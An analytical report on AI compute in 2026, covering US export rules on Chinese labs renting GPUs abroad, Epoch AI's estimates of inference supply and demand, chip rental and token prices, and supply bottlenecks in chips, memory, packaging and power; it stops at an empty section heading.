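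A Chinese lab could rent chips that a foreign cloud company owned and kept abroad, because American law generally did not stop the company from selling it computing time. Hess (2026) called this a loophole in early November, in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Moonshot, the Beijing company that makes the Kimi models, was looking for Nvidia capacity in Europe. It mainly wanted to run its models for users but also asked about clusters for training, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

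On November 19, a new BIS rule largely closed that route. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies based in China. The rule also applies if a data center takes on such customers after it has received the chips.

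"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so it scores about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, while Colossus 1 has the equivalent of 300,000. A Chinese company can still rent enough for small projects without triggering the rule, but not enough to train a frontier model. It can't easily avoid the rule by renting from many small sites, because data centers that work as one are counted together.

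Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Operators that continue without one may "face future export restrictions", which would put their own supply of new chips at risk. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about the legal status of these older arrangements contestable. The rule also requires licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

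Moonshot reacted within days by dropping a $150 million deal to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips at a data center in Indonesia, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. People familiar with the company said it normally leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas compute, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

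This forecast is for the worst case, since BIS could grant some licenses and Moonshot may find other chips. But it gives a rough idea of how much the company depends on renting compute abroad. If each major release needs a fixed amount of compute, and compute sets the pace of releases, doubling the gap between them would mean losing about half of the compute Moonshot uses to develop models. The share could be lower if Moonshot also expects delays from moving its work to different chips.

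Z.AI, another Chinese developer, was already behind schedule before the rule took effect. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. One source attributed the delay partly to OpenAI and Anthropic getting better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation reduces the compute a lab needs, so losing it makes a chip shortage worse.

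The source said the new rule could now push GLM-5.5 into the first quarter of 2027 or later, so export controls may well extend the delay, though they did not cause it. On November 23, Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, which is based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with about 3 trillion planned for GLM-5.5. Z.AI says a new design allows the smaller model to match others with 2 trillion to 3 trillion. Developers that can't get enough chips have a strong reason to look for such savings, though they would want them anyway.

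Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips within China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report that Moonshot signed a deal for 32 servers containing banned B300 chips. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight GPUs per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, far too few to replace a large overseas data center.

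*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That is nearly as much power as OpenAI had at the end of 2025, although it is split among many Chinese companies. If the estimate is right, export controls have made compute scarcer and riskier to obtain in China without cutting off the supply. Stricter enforcement could then hurt Chinese labs more than losing overseas rentals alone would.

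The rule may slightly ease the shortage elsewhere. The Business Times reports that data centers in Asia have begun approaching American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting a B300 fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in November. A 7% fall over a few weeks could have other causes, and some American companies won't want to run their services from Southeast Asia. But if the chips stay in these data centers after the Chinese customers leave, the rule will make compute cheaper for Moonshot's American competitors while leaving Moonshot with less of it.

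## Whether demand is outgrowing the capacity to serve it

Several AI firms ran short of compute in 2026 while xAI had chips to spare, so the experience of individual firms can't show whether the industry as a whole was short. That depends on whether the world's chips can produce as many tokens as people want. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) estimated both supply and demand. It found plenty of capacity for short requests but possibly too little for long sessions with software agents, and expected demand to outgrow supply. Chip rents and token prices since then provide a partial check on that forecast.

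To simplify the problem, Epoch AI imagined that all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips ran one model, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. It has a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. Moonshot has published the model, so outsiders know how much computation it takes to run. Nvidia had sold about 3.4 million of the chips by the end of 2025, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch AI assumed that they were all in racks of 72, each working as a single computer.

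### How a rack of chips answers requests

A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, the chips process all the request's tokens in parallel and store the results in a working memory called the KV cache. During decoding, they generate the answer one token at a time, reading the cache for each new token.

Computing speed limits prefill. For each token, Kimi K2.6 needs about two operations per active parameter, or 64 billion operations for its 32 billion active parameters. Reading a request of 8,000 tokens takes about 510 trillion operations. A GB200 rack can do 720 quadrillion a second, so it needs about 0.7 milliseconds. The model must also compare the tokens with one another, which brings the total to about 1 millisecond.

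Memory speed limits decoding. To generate each token, the rack has to fetch the model's parameters, about 500 gigabytes, from its high-bandwidth memory. At 576 terabytes a second, that takes 0.87 milliseconds, far longer than the calculations for the token. An answer of 1,000 tokens takes nearly 0.9 seconds, almost 900 times as long as reading the request.

Serving many users together saves most of this time, because the rack can fetch the parameters once and use them to write a token for everyone. Each extra user still adds some work. For a request of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000, one more user adds about 1.5 milliseconds of computing and 0.5 milliseconds of moving data. The rack can do both at once by reading one group's requests while it writes another group's answers. Epoch AI therefore takes the total time to be whichever is longer, the computing or the data-moving:

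time in milliseconds = the larger of (1.5 × users) and (869 + 0.5 × users)

With few users, the rack spends most of its time fetching the parameters, and adding users adds almost no time. Fetching and computing take equal time at 869 users. Beyond that, the rack is computing all the time, so more users only make everyone wait longer. The table applies the formula to groups of different sizes.

| Users served together | Time to serve them all | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each user |
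|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 seconds | 667,000 | 767 |
| 2,000 | 3.00 seconds | 667,000 | 333 |

Epoch AI's full model is more detailed and gives a little over 600,000 tokens a second for a GB200 rack. It includes speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them at once. The rack then doesn't have to fetch the large model's parameters separately for each token, which helps most when memory speed is the limit.

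Chips run slower in practice than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 tests from InferenceX, a benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, and found that the chips reached about 65% of their rated computing speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. That lowers the estimate to about 400,000 tokens a second per rack. The fastest of these tests used much less hardware than a full rack, so the figure is an extrapolation.

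### From one rack to the world

Nvidia had sold enough GB200s for about 27,000 racks. At 400,000 output tokens a second per rack, they could produce about 11 billion tokens a second. The 21,000 racks of newer GB300s would add about 9 billion, for a total of roughly 20 billion.

That total assumes requests of 8,000 tokens, which is close to the average on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to many companies' models. Requests from coding agents are much longer because they include program files and a record of what the agent has already done. At 25,000 tokens per request, the same chips could produce about 6 billion output tokens a second. At 128,000 tokens, they could produce 500 million, a fortieth of the original total.

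Much of this fall occurs because the chips read more tokens for each one they write as requests get longer. With short requests, they read 8 tokens for each one they write, so an output of 20 billion tokens a second means reading and writing about 180 billion in total. At 25,000 tokens per request, the total is still about 156 billion a second, but the chips read 25 tokens for each one they write. At 128,000, the total drops to about 65 billion because the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, and that work grows with the square of the request's length.

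### How many tokens people want

Epoch AI based its demand estimate on software engineers, who use AI more intensively than anyone else. There are about 30 million in the world, and 47% of developers in a mid-2025 survey used AI every day, which gives about 14 million daily users.

For the low estimate, Epoch AI assumed that each of the 14 million engineers uses as many tokens as the average Meta employee. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, or about 1 million output tokens per person per day if they used 25 input tokens for each output token. At that rate, the engineers would need about 160 million output tokens a second, which Epoch AI rounds up to 200 million.

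The high estimate starts from reports that Apple lets some of its engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens. At Kimi K2.6's prices, $300 buys about 25 million output tokens and the input that goes with them. If all 14 million engineers used that much every day, they would need about 4 billion output tokens a second.

| Length of request | Supply of output tokens per second | Supply relative to low demand | Supply relative to high demand |
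|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 100 times | 5 times |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 30 times | 1.5 times |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 2.5 times | One-eighth |

If engineers sent only short requests, the chips could easily meet even the high estimate of demand. With long agent sessions, the chips would still meet the low estimate but fall far short of the high one. Epoch AI concluded that a compute crunch was probably near, mainly for long agent sessions.

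The high estimate seems much too high to predict what people would actually buy. Apple's $300 a day is a maximum, and most engineers work for companies with far less money. If 14 million engineers each spent $300 a day for 250 working days, the total would be more than $1 trillion a year, about 20 times OpenAI's annualized revenue. At Meta's rate and Kimi K2.6's prices, each would spend about $12 a day, or $42 billion a year in total, which is much more plausible.

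The low estimate has problems too. It averages use over 24 hours, but engineers mostly work during the day. If they all did their work in the same eight hours, peak demand would be about 500 million tokens a second, which equals the entire supply for the longest requests. But if Meta's staff worked in such long sessions, they would have sent about 128 tokens for each one they received. The same 60 trillion tokens would then contain a fifth as much output, and the engineers would need about 30 million output tokens a second on average.

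Actual traffic was also well below capacity. The research company Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second, probably counting both input and output. Epoch AI's figures imply that the chips could have read and written at least 65 billion a second.

One reason Anthropic and OpenAI ran short is that their models are probably larger than Kimi K2.6. OpenAI charged 7.5 times as much per output token for GPT-5.5 as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI has a gross margin of about 50% and that Moonshot sells close to cost, which would make GPT-5.5 almost four times as expensive to serve. If cost is proportional to chip use, the world's capacity for long sessions with such a model would be closer to 130 million tokens a second than 500 million.

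The labs also use many of their chips for research, and other companies hold most of the rest. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out about 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, so including it would raise the estimated supply about 2.5-fold. But if only 40% of all AI chips served users, counting only those chips would bring the supply back to the original estimate. Only about a fifth of Anthropic's compute and research spending went to serving customers, so it could run out of serving capacity while the world as a whole still had plenty.

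### Agents reread most of their input

Epoch AI treated each request as new, although an agent usually resends earlier material with each request. For example, an agent that takes 20 steps and adds 5,000 tokens at each one ends with 100,000 tokens of text. Because it sends the whole record at every step, the provider counts 1.05 million input tokens, more than 90% of which the model has already processed.

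A provider can avoid reading these tokens again by keeping the KV cache between steps. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report in *AgentX* that more than 95% of the input in their benchmark of coding agents comes from the cache. At 95%, a rack has to process only 6,400 new tokens of a 128,000-token request. Epoch AI's figure of 500 million tokens a second is therefore probably much too low for real agent sessions. This is a serious problem for its case for a crunch, which depends mostly on those sessions.

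Reusing the cache saves computation but needs a lot of memory. The cache for 128,000 tokens takes up about 4.5 gigabytes per user, according to Epoch AI's figures. The provider has to store it while the agent runs a test or waits for its user to reply, and the chips still have to read it for each new token. Providers serving agents may therefore run short of memory before they run short of computing speed.

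Long agent sessions became the main use of AI chips during 2026. Quilici and colleagues write that these sessions now dominate inference traffic, and that OpenAI's business customers began spending more on agents than on ChatGPT in April. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, while people used 1.4 trillion. But agents mostly reread cached text, so they don't need five times as much computing as people do. Token counts therefore exaggerate both agents' demand for computing and the growth of that demand.

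### The growth race

Even a large surplus disappears quickly if demand grows much faster than supply. Google and the industry as a whole were each processing about ten times as many tokens as a year earlier. Epoch AI estimated that the chips' computing capacity was growing 3.4-fold a year and their memory speed 4.1-fold. It found that the capacity to serve a model of fixed size would grow at about the slower rate, 3.4-fold a year.

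At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply rises 2.9-fold in one year (10 divided by 3.4) and 8.7-fold in two. The 30-fold surplus over low demand for requests of 25,000 tokens would last a little over three years, and the 2.5-fold surplus for requests of 128,000 tokens would last about ten months. To keep the ratio constant, AI companies would need to increase the tokens served per chip 2.9-fold each year through better software or smaller models.

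Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, published in November, gives a higher growth rate for agent work. The estimate uses a new index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as computing speed (Li, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, 2026). The chips' 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold over the same year, so much of the increase came from newer chips being better suited to inference.

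If demand keeps growing tenfold a year, it would still outgrow supply at the new rate of 4.6-fold, but the gap would widen only 2.2-fold in one year and 4.7-fold in two. The 2.5-fold surplus for the longest requests would then last about 14 months, and efficiency would need to improve 2.2-fold a year to keep up, down from 2.9-fold.

Supply may not keep growing 4.6-fold. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. If that continues, total computing capacity will eventually grow at about the same rate. Inference capacity could then grow faster only if each new generation of chips brought another large improvement in memory and communication. The signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

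Tenfold annual growth in demand seems even harder to sustain. Epoch AI asked how many tokens people would buy at a fixed price, so spending would also grow tenfold each year. Engineers' spending would rise from $42 billion to $4.2 trillion in two years. Long before then, they would have to use fewer tokens than this trend implies or pay less for each one.

Epoch AI acknowledged that its growth figures are rough. It doesn't know how much of the growth comes from small models, which need less computing power, or how much longer requests have become. Many providers had also changed their prices, which affects how much people use the models. Better efficiency also makes the figures harder to interpret, because it makes a model of a given size more useful and so more popular, but also lets a smaller model replace it.

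*Inference Market (and Micro) Structure*, by the investment firm Galaxy, reported in August 2026 that OpenRouter was handling 125 times as many tokens as in January 2025. The share going to open models had risen from 27% to 75%. If the earlier share is also from January 2025, use of open models grew about 350-fold. Use of the generally more expensive closed models grew about 43-fold, or roughly 11-fold a year, so even they kept pace with Epoch AI's estimate. However, OpenRouter handles only a small part of the world's AI traffic, and some of its growth came from developers who had previously used other services.

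### What it costs to rent a chip

Rental prices are a more direct sign of a shortage, because buyers compete for the same chips whatever they plan to run on them. Blackwell chips (the generation that includes the GB200) rented for $4.08 an hour by April, after the 48% spring rise that The Decoder reported from the Ornn Compute Price Index. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* described high prices and almost no available GPUs in early 2026.

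Prices were still high at the end of November. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives figures for four Nvidia chips, the B200 and B300 from the Blackwell generation and the H100 and H200 from the previous one.

| Chip | Rent per hour, November 28 | Change in one week |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | $2.95 | Up 2.1% |
| H200 | $6.88 | Up 14.7% |
| B200 | $9.52 | Up 4.7% |
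| B300 | $10.85 | Down 5.7% |

The B200's rent was more than twice the April price for a Blackwell chip, but the two figures come from different measures and may not be comparable. The Business Times put the B300 at $7.19 in November, about a third below EconoTimes' figure. Even for the H100, the most established of these chips, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) found that the median advertised price in mid-October was $3.53, well above the $2.74 in an index of actual transactions. Comparing an advertised price in one month with a transaction price in another could therefore make prices appear to rise or fall sharply when they had not.

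Still, even the lowest of the November figures for Blackwell chips is about 75% above the April price, partly because the B300 is better than the average Blackwell chip rented in April. Only very large errors in these measures could hide a general fall in rents between April and November. The H100 also went on sale four years earlier, and an oversupply of chips would probably have pushed down the price of such an old chip first.

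The H200 has about the same computing speed as the H100 but more and faster memory. Its rent was 2.3 times as high, which suggests that customers were paying mainly for memory, as one would expect if agents had become the main use. (The H200's price had jumped 15% in a week, so the exact ratio may not last.)

There were also signs of spare capacity. In *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, Parekh (2026) wrote on November 30 that Anthropic was handing back chips and that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips by 29%, from $15.50 an hour to about $11. But $11 is close to the price EconoTimes gave for a B300, so SpaceX may have been charging too much before the cut. Anthropic may also have returned chips because it had found better or cheaper ones.

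Around the same time, *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, in The Information, cited brokers who said that some AI startups were quietly trying to rent out servers. This fits the forecasting view, but startups can also have spare servers because their products failed, and high rents give them a good reason to sublet. If these sublets were the start of a general surplus, rents should fall for the H100 and B200 as well as for the newest chips.

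### What it costs to buy tokens

Epoch AI predicted that a crunch would raise the price of tokens from large models. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected more than 21,000 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and found no general rise. The answer depends greatly on what one measures:

- The price of using the same model fell about 10% a year over 2025 and 2026.
- The price of a given quality of model fell about 52% a year, because newer models were better for the money.
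- The price of completing a task stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens per task and this canceled out the lower price per token.

The second figure is the least certain. Zhu measured quality with benchmark scores, and some models may have been trained on the test questions. Leaving out the suspect benchmarks changed the estimate by about two-thirds but barely changed the ranking of the models.

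A 52% annual fall in price means the same money buys about 2.1 times as much each year, close to the 2.2-fold efficiency gain needed to keep up with demand if supply grows 4.6-fold. But combining the price fall with that supply growth would count some gains twice, because part of the price fall comes from newer chips that the 4.6-fold figure already includes. The price per completed task is also discouraging. Customers want finished work, and if each task takes more tokens, better efficiency per token frees fewer chips.

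Falling token prices don't rule out a shortage of chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of AI at a given level of performance is falling faster than that of any other transformative technology in history. Software improvements can lower the cost of a token even while chip rents rise. The labs also put usage limits on subscribers in spring 2026, which doesn't affect posted prices.

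The latest token price data are from November, when average prices fell and paid use of AI models rose 79%, according to EconoTimes. More supply, better software or a move to cheaper models could each explain this combination, whereas weaker demand alone would normally have reduced use as well. The report covered only providers other than the large cloud companies, so it may miss most of what the largest labs' customers did.

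### OpenAI's flat revenue

OpenAI's revenue is the best reason to doubt that demand is still growing tenfold. Its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, although the company had hoped for roughly $62 billion. A company that planned its compute for $62 billion of revenue and earned $50 billion would have about a fifth of its serving capacity left over for research or other uses. Altman also warned in the autumn that suppliers were counting some demand twice, though he was referring to future chip orders.

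*OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) describes several reasons to think that customers moved to other providers, rather than that people wanted less AI in total. Some early testers disliked GPT-6.2, and one recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 over it for coding. Google's new Neon model was gaining market share on OpenRouter, and Amazon's first open model, Ergo, was well received in early December.

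However, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November and Google released Neon late that month, so neither can explain why OpenAI's revenue was flat in October. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra may have mattered more, because it left the company without a new model in October. Customers who wanted a better model would have had a reason to look elsewhere.

Anthropic was large enough to have taken all of OpenAI's missing business. OpenAI's shortfall of about $12 billion was less than 20% of Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was already $67 billion in the third quarter. Josh You found in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, and that its spending was growing faster than OpenAI's, which was tripling each year. But the third quarter ended on September 30, just as OpenAI's flat period began,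 so these figures don't show where customers went in October and November.

OpenAI's own account is also hard to check for that period. The company told Forlini that its annualized revenue from businesses doubled in the third quarter and that its advertising was growing rapidly. If both kept growing after September, its income from subscriptions or other products must have fallen to leave the total flat. Annualized revenue is an informal measure, and OpenAI would not tell Forlini how it calculates the figure. A lab can also serve many more tokens without earning more if it cuts prices to keep up with rivals.

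On balance, the high rents and the growth in paid use make it more likely that customers are moving to rivals than that demand is falling generally. Demand growth may also have slowed to closer to fourfold a year than tenfold. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annual rate of about 4.4-fold in the third quarter, close to the 4.6-fold growth in capacity for agents. If the industry's need for tokens grew at that pace, it would grow about as fast as the capacity to serve it.

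A good price index could help settle the matter. It would track what customers actually pay for one type of chip on contracts of one length. SemiAnalysis aimed to do this when it launched an index of one-year H100 rents in April. If customers only moved from OpenAI to its rivals, the industry would need about as many chips as before and rents should hold up. If demand weakened everywhere, rents should fall for old and new chips alike.

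Large deliveries of new chips would also lower rents, so rents should be compared with the number of tokens customers paid for over the same period. If rents fell while use rose rapidly, supply would be catching up. If rents fell while use stood still, customers had probably lost interest. Anthropic's results for the fourth quarter, its first as a listed company, should show whether it was gaining customers while OpenAI's revenue was flat.

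## What limits the supply of chips and data centers

Supplying a lab with a new AI chip takes several companies. One makes the processor, another makes the memory, and a packaging plant joins the two. A cloud company then needs a building with enough electricity, and technicians to install and test the equipment. Most of these steps were short of capacity in 2026. Companies can build some data centers in under a year, but a chip factory takes two or three.

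### The slowest step sets the total

Suppose that in one year the industry can make enough processors for 30 GW of data centers, package enough for 26 GW, make enough memory for 22 GW, and provide powered buildings for 25 GW. Labs will get 22 GW, because memory is the scarcest input. If cloud companies spend billions on more buildings, labs will still get 22 GW, and some of the buildings will stand empty. If memory makers instead expand from 22 to 27 GW, labs will get only 3 GW more, because there are only enough buildings for 25 GW.

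A cloud company also has to wait for whichever part of a data center takes longest, even if it orders the chips, power equipment and building at once. Amazon has built data centers in as little as eight months, but building quickly doesn't help if the memory takes two years to arrive.

Spending more can add a little computing capacity if it lets a company get more out of whatever is scarce. When chips are scarce, for example, a data center with spare electricity and better cooling can run them at higher power. Dylan Patel, in a March 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, estimates that doubling the power might make a chip 20% faster. Paying more for chips only changes who gets them, at least until someone builds another chip factory.

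### Processors

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes nearly all of the most advanced AI processors. It prints many copies of a chip design onto a silicon wafer, a disc about 30 centimeters across, then cuts them apart. Nvidia's Rubin and several other new AI chips use TSMC's 3-nanometer (3 nm) process.

TSMC began 2026 planning to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on factories and equipment. It raised the budget to between $60 billion and $64 billion in July (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026) and left it unchanged in October (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

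Most of this money will not produce chips for some time. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said it takes more than five years to develop a new process, prepare the factories and reach high-volume production. Patel estimates that building a factory for an existing process takes two to three years.

In October TSMC was building or equipping about 20 factories at once, instead of its usual four or five, according to 张 (2026) in *台积电Q3净利润7631亿元新台币超预期*. It had spent $40.6 billion by the end of September. To reach even the low end of its budget for the year, it would have to spend $19.4 billion in the last three months, 40% more than in the third quarter.

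TSMC may simply have large equipment deliveries due late in the year, but its comments on equipment had also become more cautious. In July it said it did not "foresee any bottlenecks" to its expansion. In October it said that equipment was in tight supply and that it had planned ahead with its suppliers, according to the earnings call transcript in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026).

The machine most likely to run short uses extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to print the finest details of a chip. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, and each one costs $300 million to $400 million. Patel works out how many of them the industry needs to make a gigawatt of Rubin chips a year:

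- The chips take about 55,000 wafers at 3 nm, 6,000 at 5 nm and 170,000 of memory.
- Each 3 nm wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million passes. The other wafers bring the total to about 2 million.
- A machine handles about 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time, or about 590,000 passes a year.

Two million passes therefore occupy about three and a half machines. They cost roughly $1.2 billion, compared with $50 billion for the finished gigawatt.

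By Patel's count, chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in March. If these made only AI chips, they could produce 70 to 85 GW of them a year. Patel expected the United States, which has most of the world's AI data centers, to add about 20 GW in 2026. EUV machines were therefore probably not the tightest limit yet, even though phones and computers also need chips made on them. Patel thinks the limit in 2026 and 2027 is factory space for equipment.

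Patel expects EUV machines to become the limit in 2028 or 2029, because ASML makes about 70 a year and he expects it to make only a little over 100 a year by 2030. However, an analyst on TSMC's July call said ASML had just announced plans to expand EUV production for 2028, so his production forecast may be somewhat low.

TSMC also has to decide how much capacity to build based on customer forecasts that may overlap. Wei said he believed each customer's account of its demand, but that "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore makes its own estimate of demand instead of adding up the requests. Altman similarly warned that suppliers were counting the same orders twice.

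Wei still saw a large gap between supply and demand in October. He could not judge whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their requests while TSMC expanded, according to Yicai's *台积电季度净利润创新高* (2026). He had already expected shortages to last beyond 2027 when TSMC's budget was still $56 billion, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Is Pouring $56 Billion Into New Fabs*.

### Packaging

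A packaging plant mounts the processor next to its memory and makes the dense connections between them. TSMC also does much of this work, and in July Wei said its packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth".

Wei was answering a question about EMIB-T, a competing packaging method from Intel. He welcomed it because customers who had their chips packaged elsewhere could buy more wafers from TSMC. Packaging evidently limited at least some customers more than wafer supply did.

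TSMC planned to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 budget, or roughly $6 billion to $13 billion, on packaging, testing and a few smaller items. Patel considers packaging much simpler to expand than chip production. Packaging had been the main bottleneck a few years earlier, but in March he no longer listed it among the three biggest bottlenecks. By July it was limiting customers again, so even a step that is simpler to expand can become the bottleneck when the steps around it grow quickly.

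### Memory

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers make by stacking layers of DRAM, the ordinary memory in phones and computers. A stack of the newest HBM can send about 2.5 terabytes a second to the processor, by Patel's estimate. Ordinary memory connected along the same length of the chip's edge could send only 64 to 128 gigabytes a second. Replacing HBM with cheaper memory would therefore leave the processor idle much of the time.

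A gigabyte of HBM also uses three to four times as much wafer area as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, so a manufacturer that switches production to HBM makes three to four fewer gigabytes for phones and computers for each gigabyte it makes for AI.

Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for 2027 is sold out, and SK hynix has committed nearly all of its memory output through 2029. SK hynix says customers want more than twice what it can supply, according to TechRadar. The two companies earn about 83% of the world's HBM revenue, so buyers have few alternatives.

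This memory will still go into AI chips, so not every lab will run short when a supplier sells out. The labs and chipmakers that want more than they reserved will have the most trouble getting it. Double counting may also inflate the requests SK hynix receives.

The memory shortage began with a bad forecast, which fits the forecasting view. Memory makers were losing money in 2023, so they stopped building factories. AI models that handle longer texts were already increasing the need for memory in 2024, but Patel says prices took about a year to reflect this. The manufacturers then waited three to six months before they started building. The hardware view explains why the shortage is lasting so long. A memory factory takes two years to build, so Patel expects no large new ones until late 2027 or 2028.

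Until then, manufacturers have to increase output at their existing factories or make less memory for other products. Micron has bought a factory in Taiwan from a company that made older kinds of chips. Patel's firm, SemiAnalysis, projected that expensive memory would help reduce smartphone sales to about 800 million in 2026 and 500 million to 600 million in 2027.

A large fall in phone sales would free enough memory for only about a seventh of the 20 GW that Patel expected the United States to add in 2026. If companies sell 250 million fewer phones in 2027 and each would have had 6 gigabytes of memory, they would need 1.5 billion fewer gigabytes. The wafers used for that memory could instead produce about 375 million gigabytes of HBM, enough for 1.3 million Nvidia GB300s with 288 gigabytes each. Those chips would draw a little under 3 GW.

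### The dispute over electricity

Patel thinks that American companies can find enough electricity and that chips and memory will limit growth. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental adviser on energy policy, is less confident about electricity. Its World Energy Outlook of November 2026 lists delays in grid connections as well as shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). In Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland, companies have planned far more data centers than the grids can now support.

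The IEA relies mainly on delivery times and the progress of actual projects. According to *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter summary of the agency's findings, buyers wait two to three years for a transformer, about five years for a gas turbine, and one to two years for high-end memory.

Grid connections are also slow. Projects totaling more than 2,500 GW are waiting to connect worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Many of these are wind farms, solar farms and batteries, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a data center will wait. The IEA thinks that better grid technology and more flexible rules could allow up to 1,600 GW of the waiting projects to connect in the near term.

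Some developers avoid the wait by generating electricity on site, mostly from natural gas. Orders for gas turbines to power data centers rose 70% in 2025, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*. But only 5.6 GW (8%) of the 70 GW of on-site power that developers have proposed is under construction. IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* cites technical and financial obstacles. For example, an AI data center's power use can rise and fall so quickly that generators have difficulty matching it.

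Patel's argument rests on the number of possible suppliers of power equipment and the low cost of electricity relative to chips. Only three companies make the largest and most efficient gas turbines, but SemiAnalysis tracks 16 manufacturers of gas-powered equipment, with orders for hundreds of gigawatts. Data centers can also use ship engines, converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, or solar panels with batteries.

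Many alternatives to large turbines cost more, but Patel argues that AI companies can easily afford them. Doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of owning and running an H100 from about $1.40 an hour to about $1.50, or 7%. He also thinks the American grid could supply up to 200 GW more if batteries and backup plants covered the few hours a year when demand peaks, though he admits that regulations make this difficult.

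The two sides also expect very different amounts of growth. The IEA projects that data centers will double their annual electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030, with AI facilities accounting for about three quarters of the increase. The AI share is 375 terawatt-hours a year, or a constant draw of 43 GW. If data centers draw 60% of their maximum power on average, the world would need about 71 GW of new AI capacity over roughly five years, or 14 GW a year. Patel expected the United States alone to add more than that in 2026.

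The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) attributes the agency's lower projection to shortages of both energy equipment and technology, including memory and chip packaging. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* adds that investment in these areas could allow faster growth after 2030.

The 5.6 GW of on-site power under construction would cover only about a quarter of the capacity Patel expected the United States to add in one year. But small generators can be installed quickly, so developers may not have started on many of those they will need in 2028.

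TSMC has good reason to check whether data centers will have enough electricity to run its chips, because unused chips would reduce later orders. According to Wallstreetcn, Wei said in October that TSMC had sent teams to check construction and power supplies at American data centers, and that the cloud companies were well prepared. For the next year or two, electricity therefore seems more likely to delay particular projects than to limit the whole industry.

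Power supply could become a much bigger problem later if chip production grows as fast as Patel thinks it can. He estimates that by 2030 the world's EUV machines could make up to 200 GW of AI chips a year if they made nothing else. Each year's chips would need 240 to 260 GW of power, including cooling and other losses. If 70% of them went to the United States, roughly its current share, the country would have to add about a sixth of its present grid capacity every year.

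### Late buildings and smaller sites

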